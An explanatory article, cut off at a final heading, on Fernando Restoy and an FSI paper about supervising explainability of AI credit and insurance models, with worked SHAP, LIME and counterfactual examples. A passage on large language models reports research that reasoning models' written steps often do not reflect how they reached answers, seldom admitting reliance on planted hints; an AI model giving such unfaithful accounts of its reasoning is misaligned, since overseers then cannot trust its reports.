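# Fernando Restoy on how supervisors should treat AI used by banks and insurers

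## Who Fernando Restoy is and what rules already apply to models

Fernando Restoy is a Spanish economist and former central banker who has chaired the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) since January 2017. The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves the world's central banks, and it trains and advises the officials who oversee banks and insurers. Those officials must now decide how to treat artificial intelligence (AI). Banks and insurers have so far used AI mainly to speed up internal work, but some have begun to use it in lending, insurance pricing and calculating the capital they must hold. Some of the models are "black boxes", too complex for a human to trace how the inputs lead to the output. Restoy argues, mostly with co-authors, that supervisors should press firms for explanations but leave some room for models that nobody can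 fully explain, if those models perform clearly better and the firm puts safeguards around them.

Restoy's background is in bank supervision. He joined the Bank of Spain in 1991 and became its deputy governor in 2012, after four years as vice chair of the Spanish securities regulator. Spain was then in a banking crisis, and until 2015 he also chaired the authority that dealt with failing banks. According to the BIS's biography, *Fernando Restoy*, he also has a doctorate in economics from Harvard and sat from 2014 to 2016 on the board through which the European Central Bank supervises banks. In *Overseeing banks' governance*, Restoy (2026) linked the failure of several savings banks in the crisis to poor risk management and to top executives who lacked professional expertise.

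The BIS appointed Restoy chair of the FSI for five years from 1 January 2017 (*Fernando Restoy appointed as Chair of the Financial Stability Institute*, 2016), so a second term of the same length would end on 31 December 2026. The BIS still listed him as chair in late August 2026, and no news of a successor had appeared by early December.

The FSI sets no binding rules, though its policy papers can influence supervisors. Regulation, meaning the general rules for all firms, starts with global standard-setters, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision for banks and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) for insurers. National authorities turn their standards into requirements. They also supervise, which means overseeing each firm and acting on its particular weaknesses. The FSI helps them by spreading the standards and good practice, and by running meetings, seminars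 and online tutorials. In a 2025 interview, Central Banking's *Fernando Restoy on supervision, geopolitical risks and the rise of non-banks*, Restoy recalled that the institute was "pretty much focused on training" when he arrived, and described the start of policy work as a major innovation.

Restoy has said little publicly about AI. Restoy (2023), *Los retos actuales de la industria bancaria*, a speech to the Mexican bankers' association, has one short paragraph on the subject. He said that banks were already using AI to classify customers, assess risk and control fraud. He expected further deep effects from large language models (LLMs), which train on very large amounts of text and use probabilities to produce answers piece by piece, but said it was too early to know what those effects would be in practice. The Central Banking interview lists AI oversight among its topics. In February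 2026 Restoy took part in a public conversation in Madrid hosted by IEBF, a Spanish institute for banking and finance. According to the host's press release (IEBF, 2026), he warned of three large risks: "technological disruption", the growth of non-bank finance and the spread of crypto. The press release does not mention AI specifically, and neither does the speech on bank governance that he gave in Manila three months later.

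Nearly everything here therefore comes from one paper, *Managing explanations* (2025), which Restoy wrote with Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong. He is listed third, but the names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show how much of the argument is his. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS. Prenio and Yong also helped write a December 2024 FSI paper on AI regulation, but Restoy was not an author.

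### What a model does and how it goes wrong

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank supervisors define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes sums in a spreadsheet and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory.

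Suppose a bank makes 10,000 personal loans of £10,000 each, £100 million in all. Its model uses each applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate their probability of default, which averages 2% among the applicants the bank accepts. If the bank loses half the money on every loan that defaults, it should expect to lose £1 million, and it sets its interest rates to cover that. But the developers fitted the model to data from years of low unemployment. In a recession, 4% of the borrowers default and the bank loses £2 million, twice what it set its interest rates to cover.

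A lending model can also forecast overall defaults accurately and still treat some applicants wrongly. If postcode correlates with ethnicity, a model that relies on postcode may reject applicants on grounds that the law forbids. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the IAIS's warning that such biases are more likely to go unnoticed when a model is complex.

In insurance, problems can take longer to surface because premiums come in before claims. A motor insurer's model might set premiums from driving history, type of vehicle and location. If it underestimates the risk of one group of drivers, the insurer charges them less than its competitors do and attracts a disproportionate number of them. The IAIS lists undetected underpriced risks as an example of what can happen when nobody can explain a complex model. The losses eventually reduce the insurer's profits and weaken its balance sheet.

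Supervisors call all of this model risk, meaning the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. For example, a bank could lose money by applying a good mortgage model to small-business loans, even if the code has no errors. The Federal Reserve makes the same point in general terms and adds that firms should look at their models together as well as individually, since several models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

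### What supervisors already require

Model risk management (MRM) refers to a firm's governance, documentation, validation, monitoring and review of its models, and to the supervisory guidelines on these. Much of the guidance developed around models used to calculate regulatory capital. With their supervisor's approval, large banks may use internal models to work out how risky their assets are and therefore how much capital they must hold, which gives them an interest in a low result. Restoy observed in the Mexican speech that internal models had noticeably reduced the capital requirements of the more sophisticated banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and that later reforms limited this reduction. When the Basel Committee proposed the internal approach for credit risk in 2001, it already warned that a "black box" which the bank's own staff did not understand well would give no confidence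 in the results.

The Basel Committee's core principles require banks that use risk models to meet supervisory standards on their use, including independent validation and testing. The IAIS's principles also cover insurers' risk models. Both bodies set more detailed requirements for capital models. The board and senior management are ultimately responsible for understanding the consequences and limits of the models' output, and the methods must be conceptually sound, fit for purpose and good at prediction.

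Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few authorities had national guidelines on models, and that these usually concentrated on capital models. They reviewed six documents from five countries: a 2023 Canadian draft, Japan's 2021 principles, the United Arab Emirates' 2022 standards, Britain's 2023 principles for banks, and two from the United States, the 2011 general guidance and a 2021 examiners' handbook. They left out guidelines that simply carry over the global standards on capital models, such as the European Central Bank's guide to internal models. Euro area banks are therefore also subject to model rules, but narrower ones than the review was meant to cover.

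The American part of that list is already out of date. The three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and also withdrew the handbook's booklet on model risk, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps most of the familiar elements but is less strict. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The guidance covers traditional models and most older forms of AI. The agencies excluded generative AI, which includes LLMs, and "agentic" AI because both are new and changing fast. Each bank has to set the controls for those through its own risk management.

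In substance the guidelines resemble one another closely, and the imaginary lending model above can serve to show what they ask of a firm.

The board and senior management must make sure the firm's MRM framework works in practice, and many authorities also expect them to understand the models well enough to challenge them. The US agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it, and the standing to get something changed. In the example, someone with that standing should have asked what would happen to the 2% if unemployment rose.

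Developers must document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates wants the method to be clear to all stakeholders, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority wants the people who use a model to know its strengths and weaknesses. For the lending model, the most important thing to record would be that the data came only from good years, so that loan officers treat its forecasts with more care.

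The next step is validation, in which people independent of the developers check that the model is sound and suits its purpose, normally before it is first used. The Federal Reserve divides validation into parts, two of which bear directly on AI. In the assessment of conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. In outcomes analysis, they compare its estimates with what later happened, here the 2% forecast with the 4% result. A black-box model can do very well on outcomes analysis, which needs only the predictions and the actual results, but its conceptual soundness is much harder to establish because validators have to judge reasoning they cannot follow. Under the 2026 guidance, validators may use measures of interpretability (how far a human can understand the model's inner workings) or compare the model with others when examining the theory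 is impractical.

The rules also cover models bought from outside vendors, though the authorities differ in how much flexibility they allow. When a seller withholds information, the 2011 US guidance and the Japanese principles let firms adjust their validation, for instance by varying the inputs and observing how the output changes. The Emirati central bank is stricter. It says a firm that does not fully understand a third-party model must not consider it fit for purpose, which, taken literally, would rule out much commercial AI.

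Once a model is in use, the firm has to monitor whether changes in the economy, the products or the customers have undermined the model's performance or its key assumptions. Under the 2011 US guidance, business staff who relied on a model were also meant to be able to question its assumptions when the results did not seem to make sense. Internal auditors generally check whether the whole framework is working rather than repeat the validation. Some authorities, including the British, also want an independent review of the models themselves.

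The requirements are stricter for riskier models. Firms rate their models by how much depends on them, how complex they are, how uncertain their inputs and assumptions are, and how much they affect customers. Models with higher ratings get more frequent and thorough checks. A model that decides which customers receive a marketing letter may need little more than an entry in the inventory and an occasional review, whereas one that approves mortgages or calculates capital needs must meet the requirements in full.

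Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. By their count, only "a couple" of these guidelines mention it by name, though their footnotes suggest slightly more. The British authority lists a lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex, the American handbook told examiners to consider whether model ratings took it into account, and the Canadian draft is cited for a requirement that firms be able to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome. They are still right that the existing provisions presuppose explainability, whether or not the word appears. Directors cannot challenge a credit model, nor can validators vouch for its logic, if nobody can tell them why it refuses one applicant and accepts another. An opaque model in an important use will probably also receive a high risk rating, which brings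 closer scrutiny under every one of these headings, so explainability matters most, "somewhat ironically" as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it, for the models that lack it.

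## Judging how well an AI model can be explained, and to whom

Regulators and researchers do not agree on what "explainable" means, so a supervisor who asks whether a credit model is explainable may get a correct answer to a different question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, including Restoy, distinguish explainability from interpretability. In their terms, explainability concerns why the model recommended refusing an applicant, while interpretability concerns how it got from the application form to that recommendation. Every interpretable model is therefore explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable. A small decision tree is both, because anyone can follow its if-then rules to see how it works and why it gave a result. Nobody can trace a deep neural network in this way, but a bank may still be able to describe its behaviour and give reasons for particular results.

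The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, explainability concerns "how" and interpretability concerns "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss banking-law commentary on their paper, uses "explainability" for both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't quite keep to their own definitions. They treat the Canadian draft's requirement to explain *how* a model arrived at an outcome as an overarching explainability requirement, although by their own usage it concerns interpretability. On a strict reading, a deep neural network would fail that requirement, but it might meet a requirement to give only the reasons for a result. A supervisor is probably better off asking directly how a model reached a result, or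 why.

They also expect the answer to be "yes, to a certain extent" more often than a plain yes or no, and the threshold depends on the context and on what the assessor requires. That seems right, given how partial the available techniques are. But they offer no scale for measuring that extent, so two supervisors could examine the same model and disagree without either being wrong.

### Three ways to explain a black-box model

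When a model is too complex to understand directly, a bank can study it by changing the inputs and watching how the output changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe three of these post hoc techniques.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the factors that went into it. Suppose the imaginary lender now has a model that uses only income and debt. The predicted risk of default averages 6% across all applicants, including those the bank turns down. For one applicant it is 7%, and SHAP accounts for the 1-point difference.

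The software first calculates what the model would predict from only some of the facts. The model needs a value for every factor, so to hide the applicant's debt, the software substitutes other people's debts one at a time and averages the predictions. Suppose this gives 4% when only the applicant's income is known and 10% when only the debt is known. A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Income lowers the prediction by 2 percentage points if it is added first, but by 3 if the debt is already known. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders.

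| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 4 − 6 = −2 | 7 − 4 = +3 |
| Debt, then income | 7 − 10 = −3 | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Average | −2.5 | +3.5 |

So income took 2.5 points off this applicant's risk and debt added 3.5, which gives the 1-point difference. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations of known and hidden facts, so the software tries only a sample of them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the result also depends on the comparison group. If the bank compared this applicant only with the people it accepts, whose risk averages 2%, SHAP would divide up 5 points instead of 1, and neither answer would be wrong.

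LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the black box with a simple formula that holds only for applicants similar to the one being assessed. The software invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, runs the black box on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving the most weight to the invented applicants who most resemble the real one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the weights go to risk factors, which is not quite how the method works. Here the formula might show that each extra £1,000 of debt adds about a third of a point to the predicted risk.

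A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If the bank lends only to people whose predicted risk is 6% or less, it could tell this applicant: "You owe £12,000. If you had owed £9,000, we would have approved the loan." That is much easier to act on than "+3.5 points", but it leaves out how much the applicant's income affected the decision. A higher income might also have led to approval, and which change is "smallest" depends on how the bank compares a pound of debt with a pound of income.

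All of these explain a single decision, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call local explainability. Global explainability concerns patterns in a model's overall behaviour. A bank can partly achieve it by averaging the size of each factor's SHAP values over many applicants.

### How far to trust the explanations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations in how AI models are explained. An explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted standard for checking whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible. The paper cites mostly research from 2018 to 2022 for these limitations. Newer work on credit models supports much of the list, though the problems are worse for some uses than for others.

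Hwang and colleagues found that explanations can be unstable even when the data do not change. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained models and the same people, varying the sample of other people that the software used to fill in hidden facts. In one case from a German credit data set, the first run attributed a refusal mainly to the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while another run attributed it mainly to savings, the current account and credit history. With a neural network and a larger data set of 45,000 borrowers, the top factor differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs.

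That last figure comes from a bad case; on the German data, the same type of network kept the same top factor about 96% of the time. The size of each factor's contribution also changed very little between runs, and the factors that swapped places were mostly of similar importance. The swaps still matter because people usually read the ranking rather than the numbers, and a refusal letter normally gives only the first few reasons. Better sampling cut the disagreement to 32%. Summarizing the comparison group into a few typical customers made the explanations much more consistent but moved them further from the result for the full group, so a bank can't take consistency as proof of accuracy.

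The evidence on explaining a model as a whole is more reassuring. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point, and ranked the 79 inputs by their overall importance in each model. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100. The least important inputs also kept similar ranks, but one in the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Supervisors can probably rely on at least the top of such a ranking to see what mainly drives a model.

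Results also vary with the data, the model and the measure of stability. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rates both SHAP and LIME as highly unstable on two financial data sets, whereas LIME was the most stable of the methods tested on German credit data in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). A bank therefore has to test its technique on its own model and can't rely on a general finding that the technique is reliable.

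*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) shows the other limitations in a default model built from 32,581 loan applications. SHAP ranked a previous default 16th of 17 inputs in importance. The loan's grade already reflected the applicant's credit history, so the model relied little on the default record itself. SHAP described the model correctly, but a refusal letter based on it would have left out something that influenced the decision.

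Explanations for one applicant also did not apply reliably to others. Income pushed the predicted risk in its more common direction for only 53% of the applicants examined, so "income lowered the risk" could be true of one applicant but not the next. SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten factors in common but ranked them differently, and owning a home, which ranked first under LIME, came 11th under SHAP. There is no correct list to compare them with, so nobody can tell which ranking is more accurate.

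Pratama and Tseng then had a small language model turn the main factors into reasons in plain English. They checked one case in detail, an applicant earning $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The text attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose, although all three reduced the risk in the underlying figures. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One error by a very small model doesn't show how often this happens. But the text was fluent enough to pass a casual reading, and an automatic comparison with the figures would have caught the mistake, so banks have little excuse for skipping that check.

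### Large language models

LLMs are harder to explain than a credit model with 17 inputs, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give three main reasons. The same input can produce different outputs, because the model picks each next piece of text at random from the most likely candidates. Developers often don't disclose their training data and methods. Newer "reasoning" models write out their steps before answering, but those steps may not be how the model reached its answer.

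The varying output is probably the easiest of these problems to deal with. A firm can set the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text, as Pratama and Tseng did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that false statements come from unlikely random draws. Some may, but Pratama and Tseng's model made mistakes without any random draws, so a model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Undisclosed training is harder to deal with. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes a model's parameters, the model's behaviour remains hard to predict.

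The newer research helps most with stated reasoning. In one common test, researchers slip a hint into a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, though they still did better than other LLMs. The research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that in other cases the model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

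That distinction matters for banks. An LLM may need its intermediate steps to work through a company's accounts but not to judge a short loan application, in which case the reasons it gives could have little effect on its decision. This is an inference, since the hint experiments did not involve lending.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used financial data to have four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed licences. They separately asked each model whether a given factor would push the prediction up, down or neither way. When the models also had to give a reason, their answers matched SHAP for between 29% and 57% of factors on average, where guessing would score 33%. This is weaker evidence against the models' explanations than it appears, because the models were poor predictors, they had only the factor's name to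 go on when explaining themselves, and SHAP is an unreliable benchmark. Supervisors can learn little from the result about the far stronger LLMs available in late 2026, except that they should test a model's account of itself before accepting it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making LLMs consistent with themselves, describes one such test, based on counterfactuals. The test changes the factors that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the reasoning gives debt as the grounds for refusing an application, the bank can lower the debt figure and run the application again. This does not require access to the model's training or inner workings, so it suits a bank that has bought the model from someone else.

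### What supervisors, managers and customers need

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers, but they observe that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

A supervisor needs to know what drives the model across the whole loan book, how it behaves when conditions change, and why the bank believes its own explanations, but seldom why the bank refused one particular person. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, examined firms' AI along these lines, and in more depth where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors or auditors. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results over several SHAP runs, and a supervisor could reasonably ask for that.

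Managers need enough explanation to know when to overrule the model. A director doesn't need individual SHAP values, but should know that the model relies heavily on current income and was trained on data from years when few people lost their jobs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a longer explanation may not be better. But a short one can omit a lot. In Pratama and Tseng's study, the four main factors accounted for 72% of the total weight in an average case, so a summary limited to those four would leave out the remaining 28%.

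Customers want to know whether the lender has its facts right and what they could do differently. In the United States they are also legally entitled to reasons for certain credit decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean towards counterfactuals for laypeople, such as telling someone the bank would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. But customers depend on local explanations, the kind that changed from run to run in the German example, and are the people least able to check them. Lin and Wang warn lenders that notices to customers should not rely on a factor whose ranking is unstable.

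Asking customers which explanations they prefer won't solve this, because an explanation can be clear and still false, like the account of the $92,000 loan. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert underwriters and prospective borrowers both preferred a specially trained model's mortgage explanations to those of an ordinary LLM, for reasons including clarity and trustworthiness.

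### Whether an explanation can reveal discrimination

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want MRM guidelines to cover customers explicitly, which they say existing ones do not. Firms would tell customers when they are dealing with AI and how it affects decisions about them, explain in simple terms how the model contributed, and offer a way to complain and obtain redress. The reason they give is a supervisor's one, that neglecting these things damages a firm's reputation. Customers have a more direct reason to want these protections. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) points to borrowers with sparse credit histories, whom AI models assess from other kinds of data and may misjudge.

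Bias is easier to miss in a complex model, and an explanation often won't expose it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the IAIS in which an insurer tells a driver how much each factor influenced the premium: driving history 40%, type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. The driver cannot tell from this whether location raised or lowered the premium, or whether the insurer was entitled to use it.

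Suppose the insurer charges £600 in one district and £500 in another to drivers who are otherwise identical, and most people in the more expensive district belong to an ethnic minority. If claims there cost £100 more per driver, the insurer may have a defence, depending on the country's law. If they cost only £50 more, half of the price difference does not reflect risk. SHAP would give location the same weight in both cases, because it measures how the model arrived at the price, not what claims cost. Ethnicity would not appear in the explanation if it was not one of the model's inputs.

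The explanation is still useful because it helps the supervisor decide where to look. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. The supervisor would then have to compare prices with claims for each ethnic group, and check whether something more specific than location, such as local theft rates, would predict claims just as well with less effect on the minority. Removing location might not be enough, because type of vehicle can also correlate with ethnicity.

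Many firms do not hold the data needed for that comparison. Pratama and Tseng's model passed a test for unequal treatment, but the test defined groups by things like income and debt. They had no information on race or sex, so they declined to draw any conclusion about discrimination. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose changes to the guidelines, but none includes a comparison of outcomes by group. A complaints procedure is a poor substitute for that comparison, because a driver in the more expensive district can get a mistake in their claims record corrected but sees only their own price.

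## Deciding whether to allow a model that cannot be fully explained

A supervisor who applied the existing guidelines strictly would have to reject most deep learning, because nobody can trace how a deep neural network reaches a result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a warning from the Dutch authorities about the rules for capital models, which require "plausible and intuitive" results. An AI model's estimate can look odd to a credit officer and still be more accurate than a traditional model's. CDBF calls this a regulatory paradox, because the rules could keep banks from using better tools for managing risk.

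Opaque models need the most explaining, which adds to the difficulty. If a bank replaces its mortgage scorecard with a neural network, the customers and the sums at stake stay the same, but the risk rating goes up because the new model is more complex. Complexity is a real source of risk, but the higher rating leaves the bank with little choice except to give up the model. Restoy and his co-authors suggest a way for the supervisor to allow some of these models.

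### From a risk rating to a waiver

They start with the harm a use of AI could do. The firm should meet a higher standard of explainability if it will probably have to justify the model's decisions to customers or regulators, or if a wrong output could be expensive. By that test, a chatbot for the bank's own staff needs little explanation.

The firm then sets an acceptable standard for each use and records in its documentation and validation reports how the model meets it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that, for critical decisions, guidelines could require inherently explainable models, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes, probably from several methods. They don't give an example of a standard. The imaginary lender might require itself to name the main reason for every refusal, and require the same reason to come first in at least 95% of repeated SHAP runs.

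In the paper's diagram, the required level of explainability depends on the model's complexity as well as on how critical the use is, so some of the irony in the risk ratings remains. It would be simpler to base the standard only on how critical the use is and to consider complexity in the next step, where developers have to justify it.

That step comes from the European Banking Authority, which wants firms to avoid unnecessary complexity. Developers would compare their model with simpler "challenger" models in scenarios with substantially different inputs. For the lender, these should include a recession, since its earlier model failed in one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or decision tree, then trying an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, before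 anything more complex. If the additive model achieves nearly all of the improvement that a more complex model would, the bank has no good reason to use the more complex one.

A complex model can perform better in that comparison and still fall short of the explainability standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors waive the standard in some of these cases. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models, and the shortfall in explainability would have to be limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is and require safeguards.

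The paper defines neither "significantly" nor "limited", and CDBF is wary of the second condition. With a standard like the lender's, a supervisor could at least say that 90% is a small shortfall and 57% is not. Without one, two banks with equally opaque models could easily get different answers. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the riskiest uses can qualify. They probably can, because one of the proposed safeguards is specifically for uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers.

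### What the safeguards do

In a repeatability test, the bank runs the same applications through the model again, along with slightly altered copies, and checks whether the decisions stay the same. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want frequent tests, some run by outsiders. The tests are especially useful for LLMs, whose answers vary. However, a model that is consistently wrong would pass them.

Monitoring the output can catch some of those errors. If the lender normally approves 60% of applicants and the approval rate jumps to 75%, staff can investigate within days. It is harder to detect that a model has always underestimated risk, because the lender must wait months or years to see who defaults.

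Data governance means controlling the quality of what goes into the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, shows how easily errors accumulate in COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. When the model is opaque, nobody is likely to notice that a single wrong entry changed the result.

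Human oversight lets staff overrule the model, but a loan officer who sees only a predicted risk of 7% has no basis for disagreeing with it. This safeguard works only if the officer also has the applicant's file and time to read it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), which recommends that a system that is unreliable in new conditions should fail safely or pass the decision to a person.

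A circuit breaker stops the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. The lender might set one to trip if unemployment rises above any level in the training data, or if the refusal rate doubles in a day. Somebody has to choose these triggers in advance, so a circuit breaker may not react to a kind of failure nobody anticipated.

For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, a bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once flaws appear. Since it would still have to make loan decisions the next morning, the obvious solution is to keep the best challenger model running in the background. That costs money, but it also lets the bank check continuously whether the complex model is still better.

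These measures make it less likely that a faulty model does lasting damage, but they don't explain how the model reaches its decisions. A circuit breaker, for example, doesn't help a bank tell a customer why it refused them.

### Whether complex models perform better

Rudin thinks supervisors should rarely face this choice, because the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and debt, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data properly. She found this when she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, whereas understanding the results and reworking the data brought significant improvements. She also reports that a three-rule model based on age and past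 crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin's case rests on more than accuracy. An explanation of a black box can't be entirely faithful, she says, because if it were, the bank could use the explanation instead. An opaque model is also hard to combine with outside knowledge. A loan officer who learns that an applicant is about to lose their job can see whether a transparent model has taken that into account, but may not be able to tell with an opaque one. She wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and her experience included financial risk assessment.

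Some supervisors and practitioners also tend to prefer simpler models. The IAIS paper says that insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones just to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It suggests considering a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. The Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence's *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI* (2023) is not official guidance but a record of opinions from workshops that the Canadian supervisor held with the Global Risk Institute. Several participants thought interpretable models could match black boxes if firms greatly improved their data. But participants were divided, and many were comfortable with black boxes as long as controls kept them within set limits.

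Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin on the unreliability of explanations, but they mention the opposing view of performance only in a footnote on the Canadian report, which quotes her. Their proposal does address it, however. If a simple model performs as well, the developers cannot justify the complex one and no waiver is needed. If it performs worse, banning the complex one would leave banks and insurers managing risk less effectively and serving their customers less well. A policy letter from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, describes how this could happen in credit scoring, though the harm depends on the simpler models being worse. When lenders cannot predict what they will have to disclose, they simplify their models and avoid borderline applicants, which can lead to mispriced loans and fewer people getting credit.

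*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on lending. It tests 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, using AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. It also uses seven data sets to test predictions of how much of a loan the lender loses after a default. It scores these by R², the share of the variation in losses that the model accounts for.

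| Method | Ranking defaulters (AUC) | Predicting losses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a foundation model | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| CatBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.343 |

TabPFN-3 had already learned general patterns from a huge number of other tables, and the researchers applied it to these loans without further tuning. Given 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, it would rank about five more pairs correctly than logistic regression. Earlier methods have produced similar gains. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that combined models beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points in a 2015 comparison of 41 methods. A large lender could make good use of five points, and the advantage in predicting losses is much bigger.

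The advantage of a more complex model also depends on the data. With only 750 loans, CatBoost scored 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673, a gain hardly large enough to justify pressing a supervisor to allow CatBoost. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression overtook CatBoost, though TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both.

None of this refutes Rudin, because the 33 methods did not include the newer interpretable models, and logistic regression is easy to beat. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, compared a standard black box with two transparent models on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. They used SHAP to pick the ten most important inputs, an 88.5% reduction, and the transparent models performed about as well with those ten as the black box did with all of them. This is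 one data set, and the black box was not a foundation model, but the result suggests that much of the five-point gap comes from using an old method rather than an interpretable one. A supervisor should therefore insist on a modern interpretable model as the challenger, because otherwise a bank could obtain a waiver by beating logistic regression.

In insurance the gains look smaller, though they are hard to translate into money. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compares the errors of models that predict how often policyholders claim. The best traditional model, which adds up the separate effects of each factor, had an error of 0.23956. A neural network that also considers pairs of factors, such as a driver's age and claims record, had an error of 0.23819. Combining ten such networks reduced the error to 0.23783, about 0.7% lower than the traditional model's. This percentage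 probably understates the value of the better model, because much of the remaining error is due to chance and no model can foresee every accident.

Richman (2026) adds in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* that the benefit depends on how much data the insurer has. In a study of one motor portfolio, each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the best network type's remaining avoidable error, while simply enlarging another type helped little. Richman warns that turning such gains into profit or adequate premiums takes further assumptions. Insurers may also be able to use networks without giving up transparency. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes a neural network designed to keep the effect of each factor visible.

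So the two main conditions for a waiver will seldom both be met. On ordinary tables of customer data, explanations are imperfect but often usable, and complex models may perform little better than the best interpretable ones. Complex models have a much clearer advantage with text and images, as Rudin acknowledges for images. But LLMs, which handle text best, fall far short on explainability, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that this may restrict them to low-risk activities. Predicting losses after default looks like one of the better candidates for a waiver, if the foundation models' lead there holds up against modern interpretable models.

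### Models that calculate capital

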